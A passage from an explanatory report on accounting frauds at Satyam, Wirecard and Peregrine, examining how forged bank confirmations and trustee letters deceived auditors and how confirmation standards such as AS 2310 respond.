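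| Total | 71.4 |

Raju said he had arranged the borrowing, which brought in real money. Satyam could not pay salaries with forged bank balances, and by Raju's figures its true operating profit that quarter was only 3% of revenue. SEBI traced ₹14.25 billion that had entered Satyam's bank accounts in 2007 and 2008 without appearing in the ledger. It dropped the charge that the auditors should have noticed, because it had not shown how they could have. However, complete statements obtained directly from the banks concerned would have listed the deposits, and an auditor could have run a completeness test by looking for each one in the ledger.

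In December 2008 Satyam tried to buy two companies connected with Raju's family, Maytas Properties and Maytas Infra. Raju wrote in his confession that this was the last attempt to replace the fictitious assets with real ones, and that he had hoped to delay paying for them. In a simplified example, Satyam agrees to buy a company for ₹50 billion and records the payment from its false cash. Its books then show a real business in place of that cash. An ordinary seller would complain at once that no money had arrived, but Raju's relatives could wait to be paid.

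The deal would also have ended the need for forged bank letters, because it would have left no large balance to confirm. But Satyam abandoned it after investors objected. The investors appear to have disliked the purchase itself, and nothing in SEBI's account suggests they doubted that the cash existed.

On 23 December an independent director forwarded Gopalakrishnan an email, apparently from a whistleblower, that described the false invoices and inflated bank balances. The director asked the auditors to suggest solutions at a meeting of the board's audit committee on 29 December. Satyam cancelled the meeting, and according to SEBI the auditors did nothing. They could have checked the bank balances with a few phone calls to banks in the two weeks before Raju confessed.

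Four independent directors resigned in the last week of December, and management postponed the next quarterly audit. Some accounts credit DSP Merrill Lynch, an investment bank advising Satyam, with finding accounting irregularities just before the confession. SEBI does not mention the bank in its list of that month's warnings, so it is unclear whether the bank's review had much effect.

Raju emailed his confession to SEBI on 7 January 2009. He compared keeping up the false profits to "riding a tiger, not knowing how to get off without being eaten", as the SEC quoted him. Satyam's shares fell from ₹178.95 to as low as ₹41.05 that day. By 10 January, Citibank and BNP Paribas had written to SEBI with the true balances of Satyam's accounts.

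No independent source exposed Satyam's fraud the way Bank of America's denial exposed Parmalat's. The banks sent the auditors correct figures several times, but the auditors found a way to fit them into the false accounts. Raju confessed once he could no longer replace the invented cash. The whistleblower's email may have added to the pressure on him, but the investors who blocked the Maytas deal probably did more to end the fraud, though they didn't know it existed.

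Raju's lawyers later disowned the confession, but the evidence that the cash was missing doesn't depend on it, because the banks kept their own records. The exact number of false invoices is less certain, since Satyam's staff identified them at the request of Indian investigators. Some of the invoice copies were dated before May 2008 but included an email address that Satyam created only that month. SEBI could not explain this, though it noted that the totals broadly agreed with Raju's figures.

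### Five years or eight

The SEC described a fraud of more than $1 billion "over five years", while SEBI wrote of at least eight years. They seem to have been counting different things. SEBI dated the false bank balances from 2001 and the false invoices from at least 2003. Its invoice figures cover the five and a half years from April 2003 to September 2008, which is close to the SEC's period.

The false balances could have come before the false invoices, because a forger can add a receipt to a bank statement without creating an invoice. SEBI alleged that Satyam had recorded some receipts without invoices. Recorded payments against the false invoices total ₹39.8 billion in the ledger, about ₹10 billion less than the missing cash. Earlier receipts and invented interest probably explain much of the difference.

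The false bank balances therefore went undetected for between seven and eight years, and the false invoices for more than five. As at Parmalat, the individual letters had to go undetected for much less time. A forged confirmation for 30 September 2008 had to escape detection only until January 2009.

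## Relying on a trustee: Wirecard's missing escrow money

EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, accepted letters from a trustee in Singapore who supposedly kept Wirecard's money at a bank there. For three years EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. A person briefed on the matter said the bank, OCBC, had received no query from EY about Wirecard between 2016 and 2018. Price Waterhouse had at least asked Satyam's banks about the company's deposits.

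### Revenue that never had to arrive

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. Fortune (2020) reported that the company said partner firms did this work for it in Asian countries where it had no licence. Most of this business supposedly went through three firms, which dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* names as Senjo in Singapore, Al Alam in Dubai and Payeasy in the Philippines.

The accounting firm KPMG later investigated these partners for Wirecard's supervisory board, and its *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes their contracts with Wirecard. Wirecard introduced merchants to a partner, which processed their card payments. Wirecard counted the merchants' fees as its own revenue and the partner's commission as a cost, so the partner owed Wirecard the difference.

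Wirecard had also promised to cover the partner's losses, for example if a payment had to go back to the shopper or a card network imposed a fine. The money in escrow was the security for this promise. Suppose that a merchant pays €5 in fees on a €100 sale, and that the partner's commission is €2:

| What supposedly happened | Entry in Wirecard's books |
|---|---|
| The merchant paid €5 in fees | €5 of revenue |
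| The partner kept €2 | €2 of costs |
| The partner owed Wirecard the rest | €3 due from the partner |
| The partner paid the trustee | €3 of cash in escrow, and nothing due from the partner |

An invented sale normally leaves a debt that nobody pays. Wirecard needed only a letter from the trustee to record that debt as cash, and the promise to the partners explained why it couldn't spend the money. The promise also explained why the balance would grow, since more business meant more possible losses and therefore more security. KPMG observed that the escrow deposits had grown roughly in step with the partners' revenue.

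According to an internal spreadsheet obtained by the Financial Times, the three partners accounted for €290 million of Wirecard's operating profit (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) in 2016, or 95% of the group's total.

### Papers that agreed with one another

Every quarter, each partner emailed Wirecard a statement of the payments it had processed and the commission due. Wirecard's staff said they compared the statement with figures from the partner's payment system, tolerated differences of up to 5%, and discussed larger ones with the partner at a quarterly meeting. The minutes of these meetings contained screenshots of the partner's system. The records also included contracts with the partners, letters in which the partners confirmed what they owed, and letters in which the trustee confirmed the escrow balance.

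These papers were fairly consistent with one another. When KPMG recalculated the partners' statements for 2016 to 2018 as far as the contracts allowed, it found errors that had understated Wirecard's income by a net €14 million. But all of the papers came from Wirecard, the partners or the trustee, and none from a merchant, a card network or the bank that supposedly held the money.

KPMG also found no difference between the escrow balances in Wirecard's books and those in the trustee's letters. This was to be expected, because Wirecard's bookkeepers made the entries from the letters. The trustee wrote once a quarter and gave only a total, and the bookkeepers raised the balance to that total in a single entry. Neither the letters nor the books recorded individual deposits, so nobody could match a partner's payment with a deposit.

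For 2016 to 2018, KPMG could trace €85 million of the partners' payments, about 8% of the total, to statements from Wirecard Bank. Even this evidence came from inside the group, since the bank was a Wirecard subsidiary. KPMG saw no bank statement for the other €1 billion or so, which the partners had supposedly paid to the trustee. Even if the €85 million did arrive, that doesn't show where the partners got it, because payments can be made in the names of invented customers, as they were at ZZZZ Best.

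### The trustee in the way

A bank normally discusses an account only with the customer who holds it. If Wirecard had kept the money in its own account, it could have authorised the bank to answer EY. But the trustee was the account holder, so EY needed his cooperation to get an answer from the bank, and he could offer a letter of his own instead.

Such a letter is weaker evidence than a bank's confirmation even if the trustee is honest, because the trustee is describing someone else's records. If the trustee is working with the company, the letter has no value as evidence. KPMG asked Wirecard how it had assessed the trustee's reliability and possible conflicts of interest before appointing him, and received no evidence of any assessment. KPMG considered statements or confirmations from the bank itself "absolutely necessary".

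In 2016 the trustee, Citadelle Corporate Services, accidentally told EY that it held no money for Wirecard, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Wirecard claimed in its accounts that Citadelle oversaw about €150 million. EY nevertheless kept approving the accounts, and by June 2020 the claimed balance had grown to €1.9 billion.

A denial like this deserves far more weight than a confirmation, because a trustee has little reason to deny holding €150 million that he does hold, but may have been paid to confirm money he doesn't. EY should have checked with the bank before accepting any correction from the trustee.

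### Thirty-four customers

Journalists doubted Wirecard's accounts long before the auditors acted on their own doubts. Wiener Zeitung's *Ex-Wirecard Braun will von nichts gewusst haben* recalls that the Financial Times reported inconsistencies in the accounts in 2015, in a series called "House of Wirecard". Three opposition parties in the Bundestag, the German parliament, later devoted a chapter of their draft minority report to the research by the press and market participants (FDP, Linke und Grüne's *Sondervotum, Kapitel A*, 2021).

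In spring 2018 a whistleblower inside Wirecard told its compliance department that subsidiaries in Singapore were overstating revenue. There were also allegations of backdated contracts and circular payments. Wirecard replied in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that a Singapore law firm had found no evidence of circular payments or corruption.

EY had investigated other allegations in Project Ring. In March 2018 it reported that it could neither refute nor confirm them, according to KPMG (2019). Eleven days later Wirecard, the company under suspicion, ended the investigation. It told EY that its own research had shown the accusations to be baseless and that it would investigate no further, and EY then confirmed that it had stopped work.

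The most useful test came from the Financial Times in 2019. Its reporters had internal documents listing 34 customers whose payments supposedly went through one partner, and tried to contact those customers. Eight had closed down before their names appeared beside payments for 2017, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner.

Wirecard answered that the names were only labels, each covering hundreds of genuine merchants. It said it had kept the old labels after the original customers left, to save the work of changing them. Wirecard could have proved this, if true, by supplying the merchants' names, but KPMG asked for those names for 2016 to 2018 and did not get them. KPMG's own research suggested that seven of the eight supposedly closed companies might have been gone or inactive.

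Another of the newspaper's findings needed only arithmetic. One partner handled about 7% of the payments that Wirecard processed in 2016 (€4.2 billion of €62 billion), but according to the internal figures, this 7% earned more profit than everything else.

### Six months of requests

Wirecard's supervisory board appointed KPMG to investigate on 31 October 2019. Markus Braun, the chief executive, later testified that he had pushed the investigation through against the wishes of Jan Marsalek, the board member responsible for Asia. According to Braun's account in Wiener Zeitung, Marsalek had warned that all the merchants would leave.

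KPMG was conducting a forensic investigation, which traces selected transactions to their origin rather than giving an opinion on the accounts as a whole. It wanted data on the individual card payments behind the partners' statements, the partners' contracts with merchants, and the bank statements for the escrow accounts. It received none of these for 2016 to 2018. Wirecard said the partners held the payment data for at least the first two years and that the trustee had stopped replying. Wirecard also postponed interviews and delivered some documents months late, almost all of them as electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate.

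KPMG received some documents only days before it stopped taking evidence on 24 April 2020. The contracts for 2016 and 2017 had contained no prices, but on 22 April KPMG received a batch of price agreements. The next day, EY gave KPMG minutes of the quarterly meetings for 2016 and 2017, even though Wirecard had told KPMG that there were no formal minutes before 2018 because staff had simply checked the figures on screen with the partners.

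KPMG did not call these documents forgeries, and EY might have had papers that Wirecard's staff had forgotten. But somebody had given KPMG wrong information, either in the minutes themselves or in answer to its questions about them. An inspector in this position should ask when each file was created and who had a copy before the investigation began. KPMG warned that it had not tested the authenticity of anything it received on or after 17 April.

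Wirecard's chief accountant, Stephan von Erffa, fabricated at least one document to satisfy a request from KPMG, as he told prosecutors, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). KPMG wanted to see the instruction that had authorised a €50 million payment to Wirecard in 2018, supposedly from an escrow account. There was none, so von Erffa created one in early 2020. He denied any part in the wider fraud.

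His admission recalls the files that Equity Funding's staff allegedly wrote for state examiners. It also shows why real money can mislead. The €50 million reached Wirecard, but without a genuine instruction, nothing connected it with the trustee.

### A new trustee, and a visit to the bank

The Singapore accounts supposedly closed just as KPMG began asking about them. The trustee ended the relationship in the last quarter of 2019 and recommended an Asian law firm as his successor. According to KPMG, the law firm took over in November or December, but Wirecard's board did not formally approve it until 20 February 2020. KPMG saw no sign that the board had considered anyone else or checked the firm's reliability.

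The money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, which the report calls Bank 2 and Bank 3. This helped the fraud by giving Wirecard a reason for having no bank statements from Singapore and by giving KPMG and EY new accounts to examine, which could provide no evidence about earlier years.

KPMG received copies of statements for four accounts, two at each bank, all in the law firm's name. Each account had opened in December with a deposit of €1,000, and a further sum had arrived on 16 December. The statements did not mention Wirecard. If genuine, they showed that a law firm had money in the bank, but not whose money it was or where it came from.

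KPMG's staff then went to the Philippines. On 4 March 2020 an employee at a branch of Bank 2 told them that the balances were for Wirecard. Confirmations addressed to EY followed, from Bank 2 on 16 March and from Bank 3 on 17 March. They named Wirecard companies as the owners of the money, which the statements had not done.

The papers contained one discrepancy. For both accounts at Bank 3, the confirmed balance was €1,000 lower than the statement balance. KPMG heard that the law firm had paid in the first €1,000 itself, so the bank treated that amount as the law firm's money and left it out of the confirmation. This explanation makes sense, but anyone who had written both documents could also have made it up. A small discrepancy with a good explanation can make a set of papers look more genuine.

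KPMG did not accept the confirmations as proof because it had only scans passed on by EY. It wanted direct replies from the "neutral offices" that handle such questions at each bank. Choosing whom to ask is a separate problem with its own standards. KPMG had not received the replies when it finished its report on 27 April, and it attributed the delay to the spread of the coronavirus. It reached no conclusion on whether the confirmations were reliable.

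### More than 200 million records

On 15 April 2020, Wirecard did give KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, covering 863 merchant accounts and payments in yen, dollars and euros. Wirecard said it no longer needed its partners' help to get the data because it had moved their transactions onto its own computer platform during 2019.

KPMG added up the records and compared the totals with the partners' statements for the month. The differences ranged from zero to 0.017%, which would be about 34,000 transactions in 200 million. For two of the partners, KPMG could also compare the payment totals for each merchant account. The statements also matched the entries in Wirecard's books.

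KPMG then looked for signs of fabrication in the data. It studied how often different payment amounts occurred, identified unusually large ones, calculated the average, smallest and largest payment for each merchant account, and checked which fields were blank. Wirecard answered KPMG's questions convincingly. On 27 April KPMG wrote that it had so far found nothing to raise significant doubts about the data's authenticity, but that its analysis was unfinished and supported no conclusions about 2016 to 2018.

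The number of records made the evidence look stronger than it was. A program could generate 200 million transactions and make the totals match the partners' statements. A forger at a payments company could also copy real transactions from another part of the business and change the merchants' names, which would keep the amounts realistic. Tests on the data alone can catch a careless forger, such as one who uses too many round numbers or leaves the same field blank throughout, but they can't show that any shopper paid a merchant.

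The size of the file did offer a way to check it:

200,000,000 ÷ 863 = about 232,000 transactions per merchant account in the month

An account that takes about 7,500 payments a day belongs to a substantial business, or to a firm that collects payments for many smaller ones. Either should be easy to find and question. Each payment should also have left a record at the shopper's bank, the card network and the merchant's bank. KPMG could have picked a few hundred payments and asked one of those parties whether each had happened, as long as it found the contact details itself.

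KPMG had planned something similar. It intended to ask a sample of merchants to confirm transactions, and to match the month's totals with deposits in the escrow accounts. The merchants would have been the better source, because checking the deposits would have meant relying on the trustee.

Later evidence makes it very unlikely that the records were genuine. *Wirecard-Prozess* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Markus Födisch, the judge presiding over the Munich trial of Braun and two other managers, said in September 2026 that there was no indication at all that the partner business had existed. If he is right, the 200 million records cannot describe real payments through the partners. His remark does not settle who made the records, or whether they were invented or copied from real payments elsewhere.

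### How Wirecard described the findings

KPMG had chosen its words carefully. Six days after the report, Wirecard published a summary that turned several open questions into answers.

| Subject | KPMG, 27 April 2020 | Wirecard, 3 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner revenue, 2016 to 2018 | Could say neither that it existed nor that it did not | Confirmed by the standards of an annual audit |
| Customers | Found 32 of 33 companies on a 2019 list in public registers | KPMG had proved "beyond doubt" that 97% of clients existed |
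| Data for December 2019 | No significant doubts so far, with the analysis unfinished | "Concrete proof" of the month's revenue |

The 97% is 32 divided by 33. A register shows only that a company exists, not that it was a customer. Wirecard had supplied the list, and a forger can pass this test by copying names out of the register.

Wirecard argued that a forensic investigation demands more evidence than an annual audit, so KPMG's doubts did not undermine EY's earlier approvals. The two do have different purposes, but an annual auditor also has to establish that the cash exists, and €1 billion was too large a sum to be a detail that only a forensic investigator would check.

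### The €440 million test

EY had also grown suspicious by then. Christian Orth, an EY partner, told a parliamentary inquiry that "the fire alarm went off" when he learned early in 2020 that the trust accounts had moved to the Philippines. The National's *EY partner says firm fell victim to criminals at Wirecard* reports that EY interviewed Wirecard managers in Manila and business partners in Dubai. EY also asked Wirecard to prove the accounts were real by transferring €440 million out of them in four instalments, but Wirecard kept postponing the transfers.

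Wirecard could pass this test only if the money existed, just as Parmalat could keep its promise to turn its investment in Epicurum into cash only if that money existed. An inspector might ask an AI lab to rerun a computing job for much the same reason.

A company could still fake a test transfer. If the four instalments were equal, each would be €110 million. A company that borrowed that much could send it to the auditor's chosen account, withdraw it by another route, and use it again for the next instalment. To prevent this, the auditor should insist that every instalment stay in the account until the last one has arrived. The auditor should also ask the receiving bank which account the money came from, because the €50 million of 2018 reached Wirecard but proved nothing about the trustee.

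Even a successful test would have covered only 23% of the €1.9 billion. Asking for the full amount would have been a stronger test, but a genuine trustee could have refused because the money was security for the partners. That might also have excused a short delay, but it did not explain repeated ones. Once the money had failed to arrive, EY had stronger evidence against the accounts than the bank letters provided in support of them.

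### June 2020

EY told Germany's financial regulator on 16 and 17 June that it had received false balance confirmations for €1.9 billion. On 18 June Wirecard had to disclose the problem, and EY refused to approve its 2019 accounts. The missing money was about a quarter of the balance sheet.

The two banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, said Wirecard was not a client. Philstar (2020) reported that BDO's chief executive, Nestor Tan, called the document about the account at his bank "falsified" and said it carried forged signatures of bank officers.

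Wirecard would not have been a client even if its story had been true, because the accounts were in the law firm's name. But on 21 June the central bank's governor, Benjamin Diokno, said that the money had never entered the Philippines, which ruled out its being held there in the law firm's name too. He said the fraudsters had used the names of two of the country's biggest banks to cover their tracks, according to The Edge Singapore. Fortune reported that OCBC, in Singapore, later said neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever held an escrow account with it.

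Forged signatures could explain the written confirmations, but not what KPMG's staff heard at the bank branch on 4 March. The person they spoke to may have lied, made a mistake, or had no authority to speak for the bank. KPMG heard something false even though its staff had visited the bank, so it was right to want a second answer from a department that had no dealings with the law firm.

Wirecard was insolvent a week after the disclosure. It took about five years to disprove the story about the escrow accounts, which had supposedly opened in 2015, but only three months, from March to June 2020, to disprove the two bank confirmations.

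### EY's defence

EY said that it had received false confirmations, apparently as part of an effort to deceive it. *EY partner says firm fell victim to criminals at Wirecard* also mentions statements from the trustee's banks that the accounts were genuine. This is a fair defence for the 2019 accounts, because EY had doubts, went to the Philippines, demanded a test transfer that could not be faked with forged documents, and refused its approval when the money did not arrive.

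This defence is weak for the earlier years, because if EY never wrote to OCBC, nobody had to forge a reply from the bank. A senior auditor at another firm told the Financial Times that getting independent confirmation of bank balances was "equivalent to day-one training at audit school", The Irish Times reported. The trustee had also told EY in 2016 that there was no money. A nine-month parliamentary inquiry blamed both EY and Germany's finance minister for oversight failures, according to Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021).

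EY's approvals now help the defence in the criminal trial. According to Söller's *Wirecard-Prozess*, Braun's lawyer, Theres Kraußlach, relies heavily on the fact that neither the regulator nor the auditor noticed the fraud. She can argue that her client was deceived, just as the professionals were.

### Whether there was ever a business

Braun, von Erffa and Oliver Bellenhaus, the head of Wirecard's business in Dubai, went on trial in Munich in December 2022. All sides accept that Wirecard's accounts were false and that someone committed fraud on a huge scale, but they disagree about who did it and whether the partners had any real customers.

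Braun denies all the charges. He says the partner business was genuine and that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others stole its profits without his knowledge. Marsalek fled in 2020 and has not stood trial. Bellenhaus has confessed and confirmed the main points of the prosecution's case. He called Wirecard's figures "synthetic fictions", according to dpa-AFX. Because he can expect a shorter sentence for confessing, he has an interest in being believed, so his word alone would not be enough.

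The insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has no such interest. He has found no trace of the missing money, which dpa-AFX puts at €1.7 billion instead of the usual €1.9 billion. Frank Saliger, a professor of criminal law, told Söller that Jaffé had thoroughly examined all of Wirecard's figures and the Asian business, and had concluded that it never existed.

The payments that KPMG traced to Wirecard Bank give Braun some support, since they suggest that the partners paid something. But €85 million over three years is a small part of what they supposedly owed, and money can move between companies without any merchants behind it. A real business of this size would have left records with merchants, banks and card networks, and a theft would have left a trail leading to the thieves. Födisch said in September 2026 that he saw no evidence of the theft either.

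The evidence on whether Braun knew is weaker. dpa-AFX reported in November 2026 that the court had seen sham contracts and forged account balances, but no document that proved his involvement beyond doubt. The chat messages on his phone were gone when he handed it to prosecutors. Braun points out that he had most of his fortune in Wirecard shares. The judges have repeatedly said that they find his account illogical, but these remarks are not a verdict.

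The case against a former Wirecard sales manager for Asia, who had worked closely with Marsalek, may add to the evidence. She lived in Singapore, and German prosecutors could not reach her for years. She was extradited in early 2026, and prosecutors in Koblenz charged her in July, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard* (2026). Braun's lawyers asked the Munich court to suspend his trial until hers ended, but the court carried on. As of 3 December 2026, it planned to give its verdict in Braun's trial on 14 January 2027, though further delays were possible, Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reported.

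## Obtaining a confirmation that the audited company cannot write

American auditors have had to write to their clients' customers to confirm what they owe since 1939, when the profession responded to a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company that had recorded fake inventory and fake customer debts. Auditors had no similar duty to write to their clients' banks. The PCAOB (2023) acknowledged that the old version of its confirmation standard, AS 2310, did not cover cash, although many of the larger accounting firms recommended or required bank confirmations anyway.

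The PCAOB rewrote the standard in 2023 and cited Wirecard among the frauds that had drawn attention to the problem. The new version covers financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, according to its summary. If cash is significant, the auditor must confirm the money that others hold for the company or look directly at the holder's records. The auditor need not confirm every account, and might choose those that are large, busy or newly opened.

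Many other countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its confirmation standard, ISA 505, explains how to obtain a confirmation but not when an auditor needs one. *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, guidance from ICAEW, a British accountants' body, points out that auditors must turn to other standards for that, including ISA 240 on fraud. An auditor following the international standards therefore has more freedom to decide not to write to a bank.

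The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for companies that report by calendar year it will first cover the 2027 accounts. According to the IAASB (2025), the revision requires auditors to look for risks through a "fraud lens" and has a new section on how to respond when they find or suspect fraud.

### Choosing whom to ask

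The auditor should write to whoever keeps the counterpart record, which is the bank for a deposit and the customer for an unpaid invoice. AS 2310 requires the auditor to ask someone who knows the facts, and to take account of anything that suggests this person might not answer honestly. PCAOB staff gave the example of employees who might falsify a document under pressure because their firm does most of its business with the audited company. Equity Funding's salesmen were in a similar position.

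The auditor must also consider where such information came from. If a manager says that a supplier never answers letters, the manager may be trying to hide how much the company owes that supplier. The board adds that when a company restricts access to one source, the auditor should be more doubtful about the evidence that replaces it. Equity Funding's ban on writing to policyholders should have made its auditors more doubtful about the evidence they used instead.

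These rules still leave a lot to the auditor's judgment. The cash requirement applies to money held by any third party, so it seems to cover a trustee like Wirecard's. But because a trustee knows the balance, an auditor could argue that writing to the trustee is enough. The rule works as intended only if the auditor also asks the bank.

### Finding the address

Equity Funding's auditors sent their confirmation letter to a rented office with a name like the bank's. AS 2310 now requires auditors to make sure each request has the right address, but it does not specify a method. The audited company usually supplies the addresses, and some auditors check some or all of them against the street addresses or email domains on the recipients' websites.

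One commenter on the draft opposed any specific requirement to check addresses, arguing that it would not deter people determined to deceive auditors. The board kept the requirement and called it critically important. The board was right about banks, since a forger can't easily change the address that a large bank publishes. The objection is stronger for little-known customers. Someone who invents a customer can also give it a website, and the email address on the company's list will then match the one on the site. For such a customer, the auditor needs evidence from someone with no connection to the company, such as other businesses that have dealt with the customer.

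### What to put in the letter

An auditor can print the balance on the confirmation form and ask whether it is correct, or leave a blank for the other party to fill in. People can agree to a printed figure without looking it up, so a blank form usually gives better evidence. But it takes more effort to answer, so fewer people may reply.

Suppose an auditor writes to 100 customers. If the forms show the balance, 80 reply, but a third of them tick the box without checking. If the forms are blank, only 60 reply, and all of them have to look up the figure:

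printed balance: 80 × 2/3 = about 53 real checks

blank form: 60 × 1 = 60 real checks

With these made-up numbers, the blank form is better even though fewer recipients respond. The blank form would not help if a forger intercepted the letter, because the forger knows which figure the auditor hopes to see.

A negative confirmation asks the recipient to reply only if the figure is wrong, as some of the letters to Satyam's customers did. It is a particularly poor test for invented customers, because they cannot object. AS 2310 no longer lets auditors rely on negative confirmations alone. Britain may go further with the FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)*, a draft by the British audit regulator that was meant for periods starting on or after 15 December 2024. Circit, a company that sells confirmation services, says in its *ISA 505 External Confirmations* that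 the British revision bans negative confirmations.

A letter to a bank can also serve as a completeness test if it asks about loans and guarantees as well as deposits. AS 2310 says the auditor "should consider" asking about them, which in the PCAOB's terminology means the auditor must think about asking and record the decision, but doesn't have to ask. One commenter wanted to make the question compulsory. Even if it were compulsory, each bank could report only its own loans, and the auditor would not write to a bank the company had never mentioned.

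### Keeping the company out of the post

Under AS 2310, the auditor must choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. The company's internal auditors may help with other parts of the work but not with these. Many companies and internal auditors objected that the rule cast doubt on their honesty. The board replied that it meant no such criticism but kept the rule because an auditor who hands over any of the three tasks loses control of the process.

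If a reply goes to anyone other than the auditor, the auditor must ask the sender to send it again directly. If no direct reply comes, the auditor must treat the request as unanswered. If Price Waterhouse had followed this rule at Satyam, the letters that arrived through the company would not have counted. For several banks, the auditors would have had only the direct replies, which gave the true balances.

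The old standard already told auditors to keep control of their requests, but PCAOB inspectors continued to find audits in which company staff had sent or received confirmations.

### Judging the reply

AS 2310 lists signs that somebody may have intercepted or altered a reply. The reply may come from a different address, lack a signature, or have nothing to connect it with the auditor's request. These signs can have innocent explanations, such as a bank answering all its letters from one central mailbox, which the auditor can check with the bank.

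A false reply can pass all of these tests. The forgers of the Parmalat letter put a real employee's name on it, and anyone who has intercepted a request can enclose a copy of that request with a false reply. The auditor can therefore learn more by contacting the bank again, through a phone number found independently, than by studying the reply.

Under AS 2310, an auditor who receives only an oral reply to a confirmation request has to treat it as no reply. A remark like the one KPMG's staff heard at a bank branch in the Philippines would therefore not count as a confirmation. But a telephone call can still expose a forgery.

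When a reply disagrees with the books, the auditor has to find out why. In a PCAOB example, a customer says it owes only $18,000 on a $20,000 invoice. The customer had overpaid another invoice by $2,000 and subtracted that amount from this one, while the company had recorded the overpayment elsewhere. Both sets of books could then be honest, but the auditor should normally confirm such an explanation with outside evidence, such as the customer's orders and payments. Satyam's auditors skipped this step when the difference was far larger.

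### When nobody answers

An auditor who gets no reply to a confirmation request must follow up and, if that fails, look for other evidence. For a bank account, the auditor might view the balance on the bank's own website. For a customer's debt, the auditor might look at later payments, delivery papers or signed contracts.

Evidence of what customers owe is often weak because it may come from the company's own files. The PCAOB does not let auditors rely only on records that the company produced, but it accepts documents that the company received from outsiders. When the records are forged to agree with each other, the company has forged those documents too, as Satyam did with its monthly bank statements.

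Auditors may also skip the letters to customers if experience suggests that nobody will answer. The PCAOB mentions healthcare and utilities, where few people reply, and large retailers and defence contractors that refuse on principle. Skipping these letters is a reasonable way to save time, but it also makes these the best customers for a forger to claim debts from. If the auditor considers the debts a significant risk, AS 2310 requires the auditor to tell the board's audit committee that it obtained no direct evidence. The standard has no similar exception that lets auditors skip confirming cash.

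### Peregrine's false bank statements

Russell Wasendorf Sr. owned Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, that kept its clients' money in a separate account at U.S. Bank. The CFTC, the American futures regulator, alleged that he forged the account's bank statements with Photoshop and inkjet printers. The false balance eventually exceeded $200 million, while the real one had averaged about $15.7 million since May 2005.

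The CFTC (2013) also found that Wasendorf had forged bank confirmations that went to Peregrine's auditor. The auditor could compare a statement with a confirmation and find that they matched, because Wasendorf had made both. An auditor who takes a bank's address from a statement supplied by the company risks being deceived in this way, since whoever forges the statement can choose the address it gives.

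InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges* quotes a signed statement in which Wasendorf wrote that "the forgeries started nearly 20 years ago". He used Photoshop, scanners and a spreadsheet, and learned to forge online bank statements too. His guilty plea supports the main story, but the starting date comes from him, and the CFTC's average balance figures go back only to 2005.

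The fraud ended in July 2012, during an audit by the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body. On 9 July Wasendorf tried to kill himself and left a note admitting the fraud. The CFTC (2012) announced its lawsuit the next day. Its complaint alleged that Peregrine claimed to hold more than $220 million for its clients but had only about $5.1 million (Legal Newsline, *CFTC alleges fraud on part of Peregrine Financial*). According to the CFTC (2015), Wasendorf had taken more than $215 million from over 24,000 clients, and a court sentenced him to 50 years in prison in January 2013.

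People often credit electronic confirmation with ending Wasendorf's fraud, plausibly because he could forge a letter or a web page but could not easily answer in the bank's place when a question went directly to its staff through a system he did not control.

A printout of a bank's website, or a screen that an employee has already opened, is only another document from the company, and it could be forged as the online statements were. The PCAOB regards direct access as at least as persuasive as a confirmation, but its example is an auditor who logs in to the bank's secure site with a password issued by the bank to the auditor.

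### Electronic confirmation

An electronic confirmation service carries the auditor's question to the bank and returns the answer. The PCAOB found that most financial institutions now answer only through a service they have specified. Either the auditor or the bank can engage the service. The bank normally still needs the company's permission to reveal a balance. The company should give that permission without supplying the bank's contact details, or the auditor will again be relying on the company for the address.

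AS 2310 requires the auditor to find out how the service prevents people from intercepting or altering messages, and whether its safeguards work. The auditor must also check whether the company could override them, for example because it owns part of the service. Auditors often rely on a report by another accountant who has tested the safeguards. PCAOB staff found that some auditors had not read these reports carefully enough or considered which months they covered. If a safeguard has failed, the auditor may still be able to use the service after other checks, such as examining its logs for unauthorised access.

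The service also has to know that whoever answers for a bank works there, since a false respondent poses the same problem as a false address. The PCAOB allows auditors to rely on a service's address checks, but if the service does not make them, the auditor must. AS 2310 does not specify how a service should enrol a bank.

| Attempted deception | Would a well-run service stop it? |
|---|---|
| The company intercepts the request or changes the reply | Yes, unless it can get into the service's system |
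| An accomplice enrols as a department of a real bank | Only if the service checks with the bank through contact details it found itself |
| An invented customer enrols under its own name | Probably not, because the service would faithfully deliver the customer's false answer |
| A bank employee enters a false balance | No, unless the bank has a second person check it or the figure comes straight from its ledger |
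| The company borrows money for one day | No, because the balance is real on that day |

A confirmation service therefore protects the reply in transit, but not against a dishonest sender. A dishonest bank employee is a serious threat because the auditor has contacted the right bank and the reply really comes from it. An auditor with specific doubts could ask a different department of the bank to confirm the balance, or ask the company to move the money, as EY did at Wirecard. The auditor could also ask for the account's transactions before and after the balance date to detect a one-day loan.

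### Whether stricter rules catch more fraud

Some accounting firms told the PCAOB that stricter rules would add work without improving audits, because auditors would have to send confirmations even where experience had shown them to be useless. Another commenter argued that inspectors' complaints were mostly about auditors who had failed to follow existing rules, so new rules would not help much.

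These frauds give that second argument some support, since the auditors of Equity Funding and Satyam neglected existing precautions. The PCAOB answered that it was also responding to frauds that auditors had missed and to changes in technology. It expected only modest costs because many firms already did much of what it was asking.

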